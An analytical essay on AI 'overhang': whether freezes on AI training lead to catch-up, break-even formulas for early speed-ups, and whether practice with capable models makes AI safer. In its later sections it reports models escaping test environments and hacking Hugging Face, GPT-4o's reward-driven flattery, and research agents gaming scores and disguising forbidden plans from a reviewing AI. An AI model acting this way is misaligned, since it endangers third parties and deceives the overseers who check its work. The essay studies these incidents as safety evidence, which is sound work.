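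Evidence that followers catch up with leaders doesn't show that the whole industry would catch up after a general freeze. Followers know that a result is possible, and often how somebody reached it, but after a general freeze no developer would have gone ahead for others to learn from. The evidence fits a single company's pause much better. It also suggests that a long freeze would let more developers reach the capability limit, because the cost of reaching a fixed level falls over time. More of them would then be ready to advance when the limit is lifted.

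### Technologies that stopped and restarted

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for examples of overhang in other technologies for AI Impacts and found none. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* covers the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced, and 21 case studies of sudden progress, for a total of several hundred graphs. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause had to come from outside the technology, such as from a war or a law, and the recovery had to come from an input that had kept improving, such as engines for cars. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

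The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engines had improved greatly during the pause. Jet engines went first to military aircraft and became widely available to private buyers only after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of extremely rapid progress followed. The record still did not quite reach the old trend, then stalled again.

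This is partial catch-up, about as much as the chip formula predicts. Heninger gives it little weight because few people cared about the record. The most expensive cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most. If more had been at stake, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

Optical fibre is the closest example found of catch-up after a pause. Its capacity grew, paused, and then grew quickly back to its trend. Each earlier generation of cable had needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators show a similar pattern of slow and fast periods as one design replaced another. Technical difficulty caused these delays, so they are a precedent for AI progress that stalls until researchers have a new idea, but weak evidence about what would happen if a government stopped progress.

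Prohibition seemed a better test because industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing alcohol while the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933. Heninger found no comparable production cost figures from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after repeal than before the ban, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. This is weak evidence, since drinking also depends on habit and income, and repeal came during the Great Depression.

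His last case is nuclear power plants, which were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power say that looser rules could make construction about ten times cheaper, back to the costs of the 1960s. Extending the old trend to the present would make it a million times cheaper, so even the advocates do not predict anything like full catch-up.

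Several readers thought he had drawn the wrong lesson. One argued that nuclear power is clearly an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. If governments relaxed the rules, this reader expected growth to be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then faster, with the cost of materials setting a floor on prices. That seems a fair description of unused potential, but the danger in the AI case comes from its quick release, and years of rebuilding would give people time to react.

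Another reader made probably the best objection in a comment on the AI Impacts post. Most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, so a pause stops their main source of progress. AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI. Heninger had partly answered this in the post. Jet engine development did not depend on demand from fast cars, but AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, the chips that Google designs for AI. A freeze would therefore slow progress in chips as well. In the first table, the bottom two rows reflect the reader's view and the top row reflects something like Heninger's. The difference between them is about one year of progress out of two.

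Readers also suggested a case that Heninger had missed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nearly stopped the building of battleships, and after it lapsed in 1936 the United States built an enormous navy. By one reader's count, American aircraft carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War, using aircraft that designers had kept improving all along. Others replied that the war explains the buildup, with or without a treaty. Heninger looked up the tonnage of the great powers' navies and saw something like an overhang for the United States, perhaps for Italy, and for no other power. He then learned that the data were unreliable, and at some points wrong by a factor of ten.

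Most of the graphs in Heninger's search could not have shown an overhang, because nothing outside the technology had stopped its progress. Of the cases he describes, only land speed and Prohibition combine a pause imposed from outside, an input that kept improving and a later end to the pause. Land speed shows partial catch-up, and Prohibition lacks the data. The search is good evidence that this situation is rare, and Heninger is right that nobody should treat overhang as the default. But it is weak evidence about what would happen if a government froze AI for years and then lifted the freeze.

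He also suggests that a ban destroys the hype that new technologies depend on, driving away investors, students and researchers. Money might come back quickly after the ban, but recruiting people again takes longer. This argument was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now, because AI companies now earn a great deal from models they have already trained, and a freeze on larger training runs would not end those sales.

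### How restrictions end

Heninger's remaining reason is that governments rarely end a restriction completely. The coalition that won a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban expires, and it is then defending the status quo against an industry the ban has weakened. He cites a preprint on policies that American states adopted in close referendums. The chance that such a policy remains in force falls to about 40% over a few decades and then stays there, even after a century. This is consistent with many reversals in the early years, which matter most for a limit on AI.

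When a ban does end, stricter rules often replace it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with guidelines that still prohibited some experiments. Regulators have since relaxed some of these guidelines, but the rules remain stricter than before the halt. Heninger considers this pattern normal.

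Stein-Perlman lists ways in which a ceiling on training could nevertheless disappear suddenly:

- It expires on a fixed date and the government does not renew it.
- It depends on a condition, and somebody meets the condition.
- A court strikes it down.
- The government repeals it, perhaps after a shock like the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957.

The last of these seems the most dangerous, because a government that drops a limit out of fear of a rival will also pay for a rapid build-up. Effort then increases just as the limit is lifted, and the chip formula underestimates the jump because it assumes an unchanged share of the world's chips. The naval case is a reason to worry about this, even if it proves nothing about catch-up.

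Developers may also evade a ceiling while it is in force by moving abroad or training where nobody can detect them. Checking every run above 10^26 operations is much easier than checking every run above 10^20, and any fixed threshold becomes harder to enforce as chips spread. Stein-Perlman adds that a very strict American rule could push leading companies out of the country, or make both those companies and the rule irrelevant.

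He recommends that people who design a ceiling decide in advance what follows it, for instance a limit that rises in steps. Such a limit can make a large difference. Suppose that after the two-year freeze, with its 6.25-fold backlog, the government lets the largest runs grow fivefold a year, their old rate, while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold. The backlog then halves every year and is gone after about 2.6 years. AI's computing power grows no faster in any year than it did before the freeze. Developers recover as much lost ground as they would after a sudden release, but without a jump.

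### The training pauses of 2026

Two leading companies, including OpenAI, stopped some of their training in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller ones continued. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed after 11 days, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training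 after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic delayed training without an incident prompting it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would last six weeks or more.

These pauses are too short to show which model is right. With h at 2.5, a six-week delay would allow a training run about 11% larger and recover about three and a half weeks of the delay. For the two OpenAI pauses, the extra computing power comes to about 3 or 4%. Release dates vary for ordinary reasons by much more than these effects. Outsiders also do not know when the next model would have appeared without the pause, or how large it would have been.

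The pauses were also partial. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research would continue and make up some, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Nothing in the announcement rules this out, and if it is true, the pause created almost no backlog.

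The companies' own statements tend to suggest that time lost in a pause is not recovered. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it said that the September pause had a real competitive cost, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). A company that expected to catch up within weeks would have less reason to complain. But both companies benefit from appearing to have made a sacrifice, and both were comparing themselves with rivals who kept going, so their statements are weak evidence about a pause that covered everyone.

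Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The article cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If so, a long freeze would also hold back the tools that speed up research, and developers would restart with weaker AI assistants than they would otherwise have had. This favours the resumption model, but developers could also use the chips accumulated during the freeze to run many more copies of the assistants they did have.

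The OpenAI pauses are more informative about how pauses end. The company restarted small runs in August but held back the largest one. Before the October restart, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. Afterwards it kept frontier training cut off from the internet, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports. This restart was closer to Asilomar than to a sudden release. Anthropic's delay has no fixed end either, since Amodei said the company would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. In each case, though, the company that wanted to resume also decided when it was safe to do so.

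## How much early speed-up is paid back later

After a freeze, developers may make up some of the progress they missed. The overhang argument also requires that progress after an early speed-up be slower than it otherwise would have been, so that some of the lost time is recovered. Christiano estimated this effect in a reply to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay that argues against advancing AI as a way to improve safety. He thought it very plausible that making AI look one year better now would shorten overall timelines by only half a year. People would then lose a year now and get half a year back later. If later years are worth twice as much as years now, the loss and the gain cancel out.

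Suppose dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in ten years. A discovery immediately moves developers a year ahead, but dangerous AI arrives only half a year sooner, in nine and a half years. The remaining progress would have taken nine years and now takes nine and a half, so people have an extra half-year with the more advanced systems before dangerous AI arrives.

### The break-even formula

Let r be the number of years by which timelines shorten for each year of early speed-up. Let v be the worth of a later year, measured in present years, where a year's worth is how much people can do in it to reduce the danger. The speed-up costs one present year and returns 1 − r later ones, so its net cost is 1 − v(1 − r). It breaks even when

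v = 1 / (1 − r).

| r | Time that comes back for each year of speed-up | Worth of a later year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 years | 1.25 present years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 years | 2 present years |
| 0.8 | 0.2 years | 5 present years |

The last column rises slowly at first and then steeply, so a small error in r matters much more when r is high. At r = 0.9, a later year has to be worth ten present years.

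Christiano's claim that overhangs "claw back most" of the benefit of slowing down means, in this notation, that v(1 − r) is between 0.5 and 1. With his r of 0.5, that holds if v is between 1 and 2, so later time needs to be only somewhat more valuable than time now. At the same r, the speed-up is good in itself only if v is above 2.

Christiano also guessed that most of the safety community's work is less than a tenth as useful as work done near the end, when the danger is closest, though he put the average difference lower. Taken literally, a tenfold difference would justify a speed-up even at r = 0.9. He did not draw that conclusion, and one good reason not to is that the time regained may come long before the end.

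Suppose the value of a year doubles with every three years' worth of progress towards dangerous AI, and half of a one-year speed-up is later returned as a slowdown (r = 0.5). If the half-year comes back after one year's worth of progress, it is worth about 0.63 present years, and the speed-up is a net loss. If it comes back after three years' worth, the speed-up breaks even. After six years' worth, the half-year is worth two present years. A speed-up that runs into a chip shortage almost immediately therefore returns its time when a year is still worth relatively little.

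### What sets r

If the quality of AI were the only limit on progress, r would be 1. Christiano expects it to be lower because progress also depends on other processes that take time. Companies raise their spending in stages, chips improve from one generation to the next, people train for years to enter the field, and product teams have to build things that customers want. More impressive AI can speed up all of these, but by less than the full year.

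Suppose a technique makes AI look a year more advanced, but others would soon have found it anyway. Its only lasting effect is then that other inputs arrive earlier.

| Input | Share of AI progress it drives | How far the technique brings it forward | Effect on timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper chips | 40% | 3 months | 1.2 months |
| Money for larger training runs | 30% | 8 months | 2.4 months |
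| Trained researchers and engineers | 15% | 4 months | 0.6 months |
| Products, and what developers learn from them | 15% | 8 months | 1.2 months |
| All four | 100% | | 5.4 months |

Timelines shorten by 5.4 months for 12 months of speed-up, so r, the share of the speed-up that is not paid back, is 0.45. For the speed-up to be worthwhile, a later year has to be worth about 1.8 present ones. The estimate in the chips row matters most and is the least certain. If AI sales lead chip makers to bring their plans forward by nine months instead of three, r rises to 0.65 and a later year has to be worth about 2.9 present ones. Advocates of the overhang argument therefore have to believe that AI sales have little effect on the chip industry's schedule.

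In the comments on his January 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5% increase in total AI investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted a single year. He said the answer depended on how fast investment was already growing, how much of that growth would have happened regardless, how quickly extra money stops helping, and how much skilled people matter. If investment was growing by half each year, a 2 to 5% increase equals about two and a half to six weeks of ordinary growth, so his guess implies an r of 0.3 to 0.4.

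The chip estimates for a two-year freeze give another range for r. If a speed-up from larger training runs works like that freeze in reverse, r is the share of the delay that developers never recover. That share is about 0.43 if the chips available for a run grow 2.5-fold a year, and from about 0.15 to 0.75 across the other growth rates considered for the freeze. At break-even, a later year could therefore be worth anywhere from 1.2 to 4 present years. Christiano's 0.5 falls within the range for r, but the range is too wide to show whether a given speed-up is a net benefit.

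### Does early progress compound?

Conjecture thought that an early gain would grow with time. Its essay describes progress as an S-curve that looks exponential until a research direction runs out. In its hypothetical graph of two rising curves, the one that starts slightly higher reaches the first "lethal" AGI much sooner. Conjecture concluded that raising an exponential slightly at an early stage can bring catastrophe significantly closer.

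Rohin Shah, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that the graph showed a large increase, which he read as a third to a half of all the progress left before catastrophe. He thought a researcher would need something like a training method that gets GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing power to have that much effect. Another commenter noticed that the raised curve was about twice as high as the original. A jump that brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15 must have been worth five years of the whole field's work.

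The mathematics supports them. Let capability grow as C(t) = C₀e^(kt), and let a discovery multiply it by 1 + s today. Developers then reach any later level sooner by

ln(1 + s) / k,

and the level itself does not appear in the formula. If capability doubles every year and a discovery adds 10%, developers reach every later milestone about 50 days early. Ten years on, capability stands at about 1,126 times its original level instead of 1,024, so the gap between the curves has grown a thousandfold. Measured in time, it is still 50 days. On a graph with an ordinary vertical scale, the reader sees the vertical gap.

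Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound, because someone at the bottom of the curve cannot easily tell how large the effect of a small step will become. It gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment now. Growing at 20% a year, that becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years, and less if the discovery comes later. Shah asked why the discovery should be worth the same amount at both dates, which is the right question because the effect of a delay depends on the answer. If the whole field grows by 20% a year and the discovery's value grows with it, making the discovery a year later attracts $2.4 billion, which also reaches $12.4 billion by the same date. If the discovery attracts $2 billion whenever someone makes it, a year's delay leaves the total about $2 billion lower, and the effect on timelines depends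 on how much the rest of the field is spending by then.

Neither exponential growth nor hyperbolic growth, which accelerates towards a finite date, supports Conjecture's case. One commenter, who had joined OpenAI, agreed about exponential growth but suggested that hyperbolic growth might support Conjecture. If the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached, as it does under both kinds of growth, getting from one level to a higher one takes the same time whenever developers start. A jump therefore saves exactly the time that the skipped stretch would have taken.

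This is the case r = 1, where every milestone arrives the full year earlier and none of that year is paid back later. However valuable later time is, the speed-up cannot break even. Shah's reply therefore shows that an early speed-up does not multiply, but the whole original loss of time remains. Christiano's lower figure depends on the separate claim that the supply of chips, money and people grows partly on its own schedule, independent of AI progress.

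Conjecture's argument would need r to be greater than 1, which happens when a discovery makes the field permanently faster. Suppose AGI is ten years away and a discovery saves a week of work. If the discovery also draws in enough people and money to make all later work 1% faster, AGI arrives about six weeks early instead of one.

Conjecture gave a better reason than its graph to doubt that early speed-up is fully paid back later. It argued that today's approach of training ever larger general language models was a historical accident. The field could have settled on symbolic systems or on splitting problems among small neural networks, and Conjecture thought some of those alternatives would have been safer. In its view, GPT-2 and GPT-3 set the field's direction by showing how well larger models work. If so, those two models did more than bring forward progress that would have happened anyway.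 This is plausible for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but less so for work that made already large models easier to use.

The only data in the discussion came from a contributor at AI Impacts, who compared two simple models. In the first, progress follows a trend that depends only on the date, so an unusually large advance barely changes what comes afterwards and r is close to 0. In the second, advances arrive at random and add up, so a large one brings every later level forward and r is 1. The group's data on AI and other technologies suggested that a large advance had no effect on the percentage rate of progress after it, which fits the second model and counts against Christiano's view.

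The contributor nevertheless guessed that Christiano was right, and preferred a third model in which researchers draw advances from a limited stock, so that finding one early leaves fewer to find. The work was unpublished and very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. Progress in most of the technologies it covered had not yet begun to slow, which is when a limited stock would be hardest to detect. The work is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that r is far below 1.

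### When closing an overhang is clearly good

The commenter who had joined OpenAI also asked when closing an overhang would be obviously good, and named two conditions:

1. There is an extremely high chance that somebody will close the overhang sooner or later anyway.
2. Closing it early has no effect on progress beyond that point. Impressive demonstrations do not cause anyone to spend more or to spend sooner, and people who have the new abilities for longer do not get extra ideas from them. The overhang is also not the only thing between the present and AGI.

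The commenter illustrated the ideal case with an imaginary button. Suppose everyone knows that AGI will arrive in exactly ten years, and pressing the button makes five years' worth of research happen instantly. Nobody makes any progress for the next five years, and then research resumes on its old track. AGI arrives on the same date as before, so r is 0, and people have had five extra years with systems halfway to AGI.

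The last part of the second condition excludes the commenter's counterexample, a world in which closing the overhang would be enough to reach dangerous AI. That world has no later stages of progress to slow down, so the time lost to an early speed-up can't be regained. An ordinary overhang becomes more like this case as AI approaches the dangerous level.

It matters whether others would have closed the overhang anyway, because a discovery that nobody else would have made speeds up progress permanently. Let r be the share of the early speed-up that is never paid back. Suppose there is an 80% chance that others would have closed the overhang anyway, with an r of 0.5, and a 20% chance that they never would have, with an r of 1. The average r is then 0.6, and a later year has to be worth 2.5 present years, instead of 2, for the speed-up to be worthwhile. At even odds, it has to be worth 4. Conjecture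 raised this concern when it warned researchers not to assume that what is obvious to them is obvious to everyone, since before ChatGPT only a few people worked at the cutting edge and the market put little pressure on them.

The commenter concluded that the prudent decision is to leave an overhang open unless both conditions are certain to hold. This is too strict, because the conditions describe a speed-up with no downside, and a speed-up with some downside can still be worthwhile if later time is valuable enough. Shah replied that a rule against anything with a negative effect would forbid all work that advances capabilities, and asked why someone who held it had joined OpenAI. The commenter withdrew the strong version and said instead that closing an overhang usually helps much less than shorter timelines hurt, which is a claim about r and v. When Shah asked for the argument behind this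 claim, the commenter pointed to the incentives that favour capabilities work. Those incentives are relevant to how much to trust an estimate of r and v, but can't be used to produce one.

### Why the balance changed around GPT-3

Christiano thought faster progress had probably switched from helpful to harmful, on balance, around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, he wrote, the world would probably be in a better position. AI might have reached its early-2023 level in 2018, but progress after GPT-3 would have been slower because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and been doing larger training runs. The world would have had more time to respond, and researchers would have done more good safety work.

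These dates match his other example. A ten-year lead at GPT-3 shrinks to five years at the capability level of early 2023, so r is 0.5 over that stretch. Developers take eight years to make progress that actually took less than three. He did not explain how anyone could have paid for GPT-3's computing power in 2010, so the example works best as a thought experiment about finding the ideas early.

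The formula explains why there should be a turning point. While dangerous AI is far off, a later year is worth many times more than a present one, so v is high. As the danger gets closer, present years become more valuable and v falls. With r at 0.5, speeding up becomes a net loss once a later year is worth less than twice a present one. Christiano's earlier statements fit this. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) reports that he believed speeding up AI might leave society less prepared, but that other considerations offset this risk.

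Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, when by his own account faster AI progress was still roughly neutral or better. But RLHF's commercial effects came with ChatGPT in late 2022, so the speed-up that critics care about falls in the period when he too considers faster progress harmful.

Conjecture agreed with him about the switch but put it slightly earlier, at GPT-2 or whatever event made the current approach dominant. The two sides disagreed much less than their tone suggests. Both thought that by 2023 further speed-ups were harmful, but they differed over how much of the harm later progress would undo.

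Christiano also thought it fairly likely that he would later judge his own date wrong, because good safety work might turn out to have begun only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks. In that case, a year in 2023 was worth so much less than a year near the end that faster progress was still beneficial. He also acknowledged that if catastrophically risky AI was very close, faster progress in 2023 could be significantly harmful. The first possibility raises v. The second leaves little time for slower progress later to offset the early speed-up.

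### What the side effects cost safety research

How much all this matters to a safety researcher choosing a project depends on how much safety research speeds AI up in the first place. A comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, apparently also by Christiano, estimates the harm as a share of the good that safety research does. It multiplies three numbers:

- A is the number of people working on existential safety divided by the number of AI researchers, between 1% and 10% depending on the definition.
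- B is how much safety researchers who ignore side effects advance capabilities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10%.
- C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. The commenter guessed 10, on the view that safety research is about a tenth of all the useful preparation that a lost month would cut short.

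For every month of safety progress, the researchers add A × B months of capabilities progress, and each of those months does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. The total harm is 1% of the value of safety research if A is 1%, and 10% if A is 10%. Conjecture warned that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, but the estimate accounts for this because A counts everyone in safety research.

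The commenter's own figure was nearer 1%. The commenter attributed less than 30% of the shortening of timelines to capabilities research, and the rest to better chips, experience with products and a growing pool of skilled people. This alone lowers the range to between 0.3% and 3%. The commenter also guessed that avoiding the side effects by giving up 30% of possible safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as simply doing less of everything, partly because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

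B is the number people dispute most. The commenter thought many in the safety community would put it near 100%, and some would put it near 1,000% for the alignment work they consider good.

| B | Harm as a share of benefit, if A is 1% | Harm as a share of benefit, if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

At the bottom right, safety research does ten times as much harm as good. The commenter accepted that side effects would be worth thinking about if B were 100%, and a major consideration in choosing projects if it were 1,000%. Nobody in the discussion measured B, so the estimate is mainly useful for showing which belief the disagreement depends on.

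C is also open to challenge. *A note about differential technological development* rejects the common defence that a project advances alignment more than capabilities. In its toy model, the scarce resource is serial time, the years needed for work whose steps must be done in order. A line of research that needs 25 consecutive years succeeds if AGI is 26 years away and fails if someone has brought it two years closer, however many researchers join. On this view, ten months of extra safety effort cannot make up for one lost month, because effort cannot replace serial time.

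The serial view also weakens the case for payback. If a year counts about the same whenever it falls, v is close to 1 and any r above zero is a net loss. A lower r still helps, though. At r = 0.5, a two-year speed-up brings AGI only one year closer, and the 25-year project just finishes in time. The A × B × C comment dismisses the idea that alignment is serial while capabilities work can be spread across many people, because nobody has offered evidence for it. But the comment offers no evidence against the idea either, and both kinds of research probably contain some steps that can't be sped up.

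The average across safety research is a poor guide to any particular project. Most safety researchers may barely affect capabilities while a few affect them a great deal, so an average B of 10% is compatible with a B above 100% for RLHF. Christiano allowed for this in January 2023, when he wrote that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation.

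## Does practice with real systems make AI safer?

If half of an early speed-up comes back later as slower progress, the speed-up breaks even only when a later year is worth two present ones. The practice premise has to supply that extra value, and it contains three claims:

1. Safety work does more good when AI is close to dangerous.
2. Researchers can study some problems only in capable models.
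3. Society adapts better to many small steps than to one large one.

Christiano's case rests on the two claims about research, while OpenAI also leans heavily on the claim about society.

### Why a late year might be worth more

The value of a year of safety work depends on how many people do it, how much each gets done, and how much of the result still holds for the systems that turn out to be dangerous. Suppose that when dangerous systems are near, there are three times as many researchers, each gets 50% more done, and the share of results that still holds rises from 30% to 60%. A year of work at that point would be worth 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9 years of work now. This is close to Christiano's guess that most present work is less than a tenth as useful as work near the end, so his guess doesn't need extreme assumptions.

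He gives reasons for all three increases. He says so little work on reducing AI risk was under way in 2018 that losing a week of it mattered little. He also thinks researchers rarely make progress on advanced problems before basic solutions are in use, and that a plan to fix an exotic failure persuades few people if nobody has seen it happen. On whether results still hold, he argues that much of the older alignment work solved parts of problems that RLHF also solves and missed the ways RLHF fails. AI Impacts adds that people working shortly before powerful AI arrives will have a clearer idea of what it looks like, and perhaps more political opportunities to act on it.

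AI that helps safety researchers get more done also helps capabilities researchers. If AI assistants make both kinds of research three times as fast, a calendar year holds three times as much safety work, but AI also crosses the dangerous range in about a third of the time. The total amount of safety work done during the crossing is then about the same as without the assistants. The speedup therefore makes late years more valuable for safety only if safety work speeds up more than capabilities work does. OpenAI accepted something close to this in 2023, when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase.

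The present years may also be more useful for safety work than Christiano thinks. Soares, who commented on a draft of that OpenAI statement, argued that if capabilities stopped advancing immediately, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to catch up on, such as working out what goes on inside existing models. If he is right, speeding up AI takes away time that researchers could have used for that work.

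### Problems that weak models do not show

Christiano's research is decent evidence that some safety work has to wait for capable models. In 2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype of RLHF for the language models of the time, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. OpenAI completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working in models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but by his account he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

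He also concludes that, because most of the follow-up research worked poorly at the scale of GPT-3, researchers could have spent those years on methods that work in smaller models and waited for others to develop RLHF. He calls this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. So even if some problems need capable models, that can be a reason against hurrying, because those models were coming anyway.

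A more recent example comes from AI agents that work for a long time without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use such a model and saw failures that its tests had not covered. If an agent takes an unwanted action with probability p at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in n steps is

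1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving at each step, it will misbehave in about 1% of ten-step tests and 86% of 2,000-step tasks. An agent can therefore pass a short test and still be very likely to misbehave on a long task.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also trained the model further, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. OpenAI reports that when the model did better on these tests, it also behaved more safely in use. This is the company's account of its own repairs, but the order of events suggests that OpenAI needed a capable model and a limited group of users to make them, not a public release.

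Some critics worry that RLHF makes problems harder to study because it removes the visible symptoms. Christiano replies that developers can still train models without it, or let weak judges train a model and have stronger judges check the result. He expects RLHF to make realistic failures easier to produce, especially models that learn to mislead the people who rate them. OpenAI publicly released a mild example of such a model in April 2025.

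### The flattering update to GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

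The company believes that several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI did not need 500 million users to discover the flattery problem. A test for flattery would probably have caught it, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured it, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand liked it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. It has since decided to add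 tests for flattery, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to offer some updates first to volunteers.

OpenAI did need wide release to learn that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Laboratory tests of a model can't show how the public will use it.

Wide release should also reveal rare failures, and the same formula gives the number of conversations needed. If a failure occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, testers who read 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. With 300,000 conversations, the chance is 95%. ChatGPT, with 500 million users a week, handles that many in a small fraction of a day, so a limited trial could expose nearly all failures that common before most users encountered them. But a trial has to measure something that would reveal the failure. The GPT-4o trial recorded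 whether users were pleased, which is a poor way to detect flattery because flattery pleases them.

Developers can now learn some of this without a trial. According to the news digest AI Brief (2026), OpenAI described a method in June 2026 for predicting a new model's behaviour from about 1.3 million past conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the method predicts that a behaviour will occur 10 times in 100,000 conversations, the true figure has about an even chance of lying between 7 and 15. OpenAI has those conversations only because it released earlier models widely, so the method is partly a benefit of gradual deployment. But it also reduces the need to use the next wide release as an experiment.

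### AI agents as safety researchers

Capable models can also help as researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known failures in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, flattery, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the goal instead of doing what the user wants.

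Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and saw its score before trying again. On each benchmark the score was the share of the safety gap that the method closed:

(trained model's result − original result) / (perfect result − original result).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, while one that closed 60% on all three would score 60%. The researchers disqualified methods that significantly damaged general ability and barred the agents from copying behaviour from a stronger model. They also kept one benchmark hidden for each failure.

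Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top methods beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on their own proposals. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures the researchers covered, and passed it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the 85% that the agents closed with 20% for the researchers, but the researchers' figure is an average of their proposals. Claude's lead over the best human proposal was 20%.

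This supports the claim that safety work gets cheaper as models improve. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a person. But the agents worked on failures that people had already described and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new at the frontier or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes experiments on them slow. They warn that alignment "may improve more slowly than capability". In that case AI assistants would help safety work less in the last years before dangerous AI than Christiano hopes.

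The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most often an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed proposals. None of these attempts became a reported method. Nobody could have studied this behaviour in the small models, which can't do research well enough to cheat at it.

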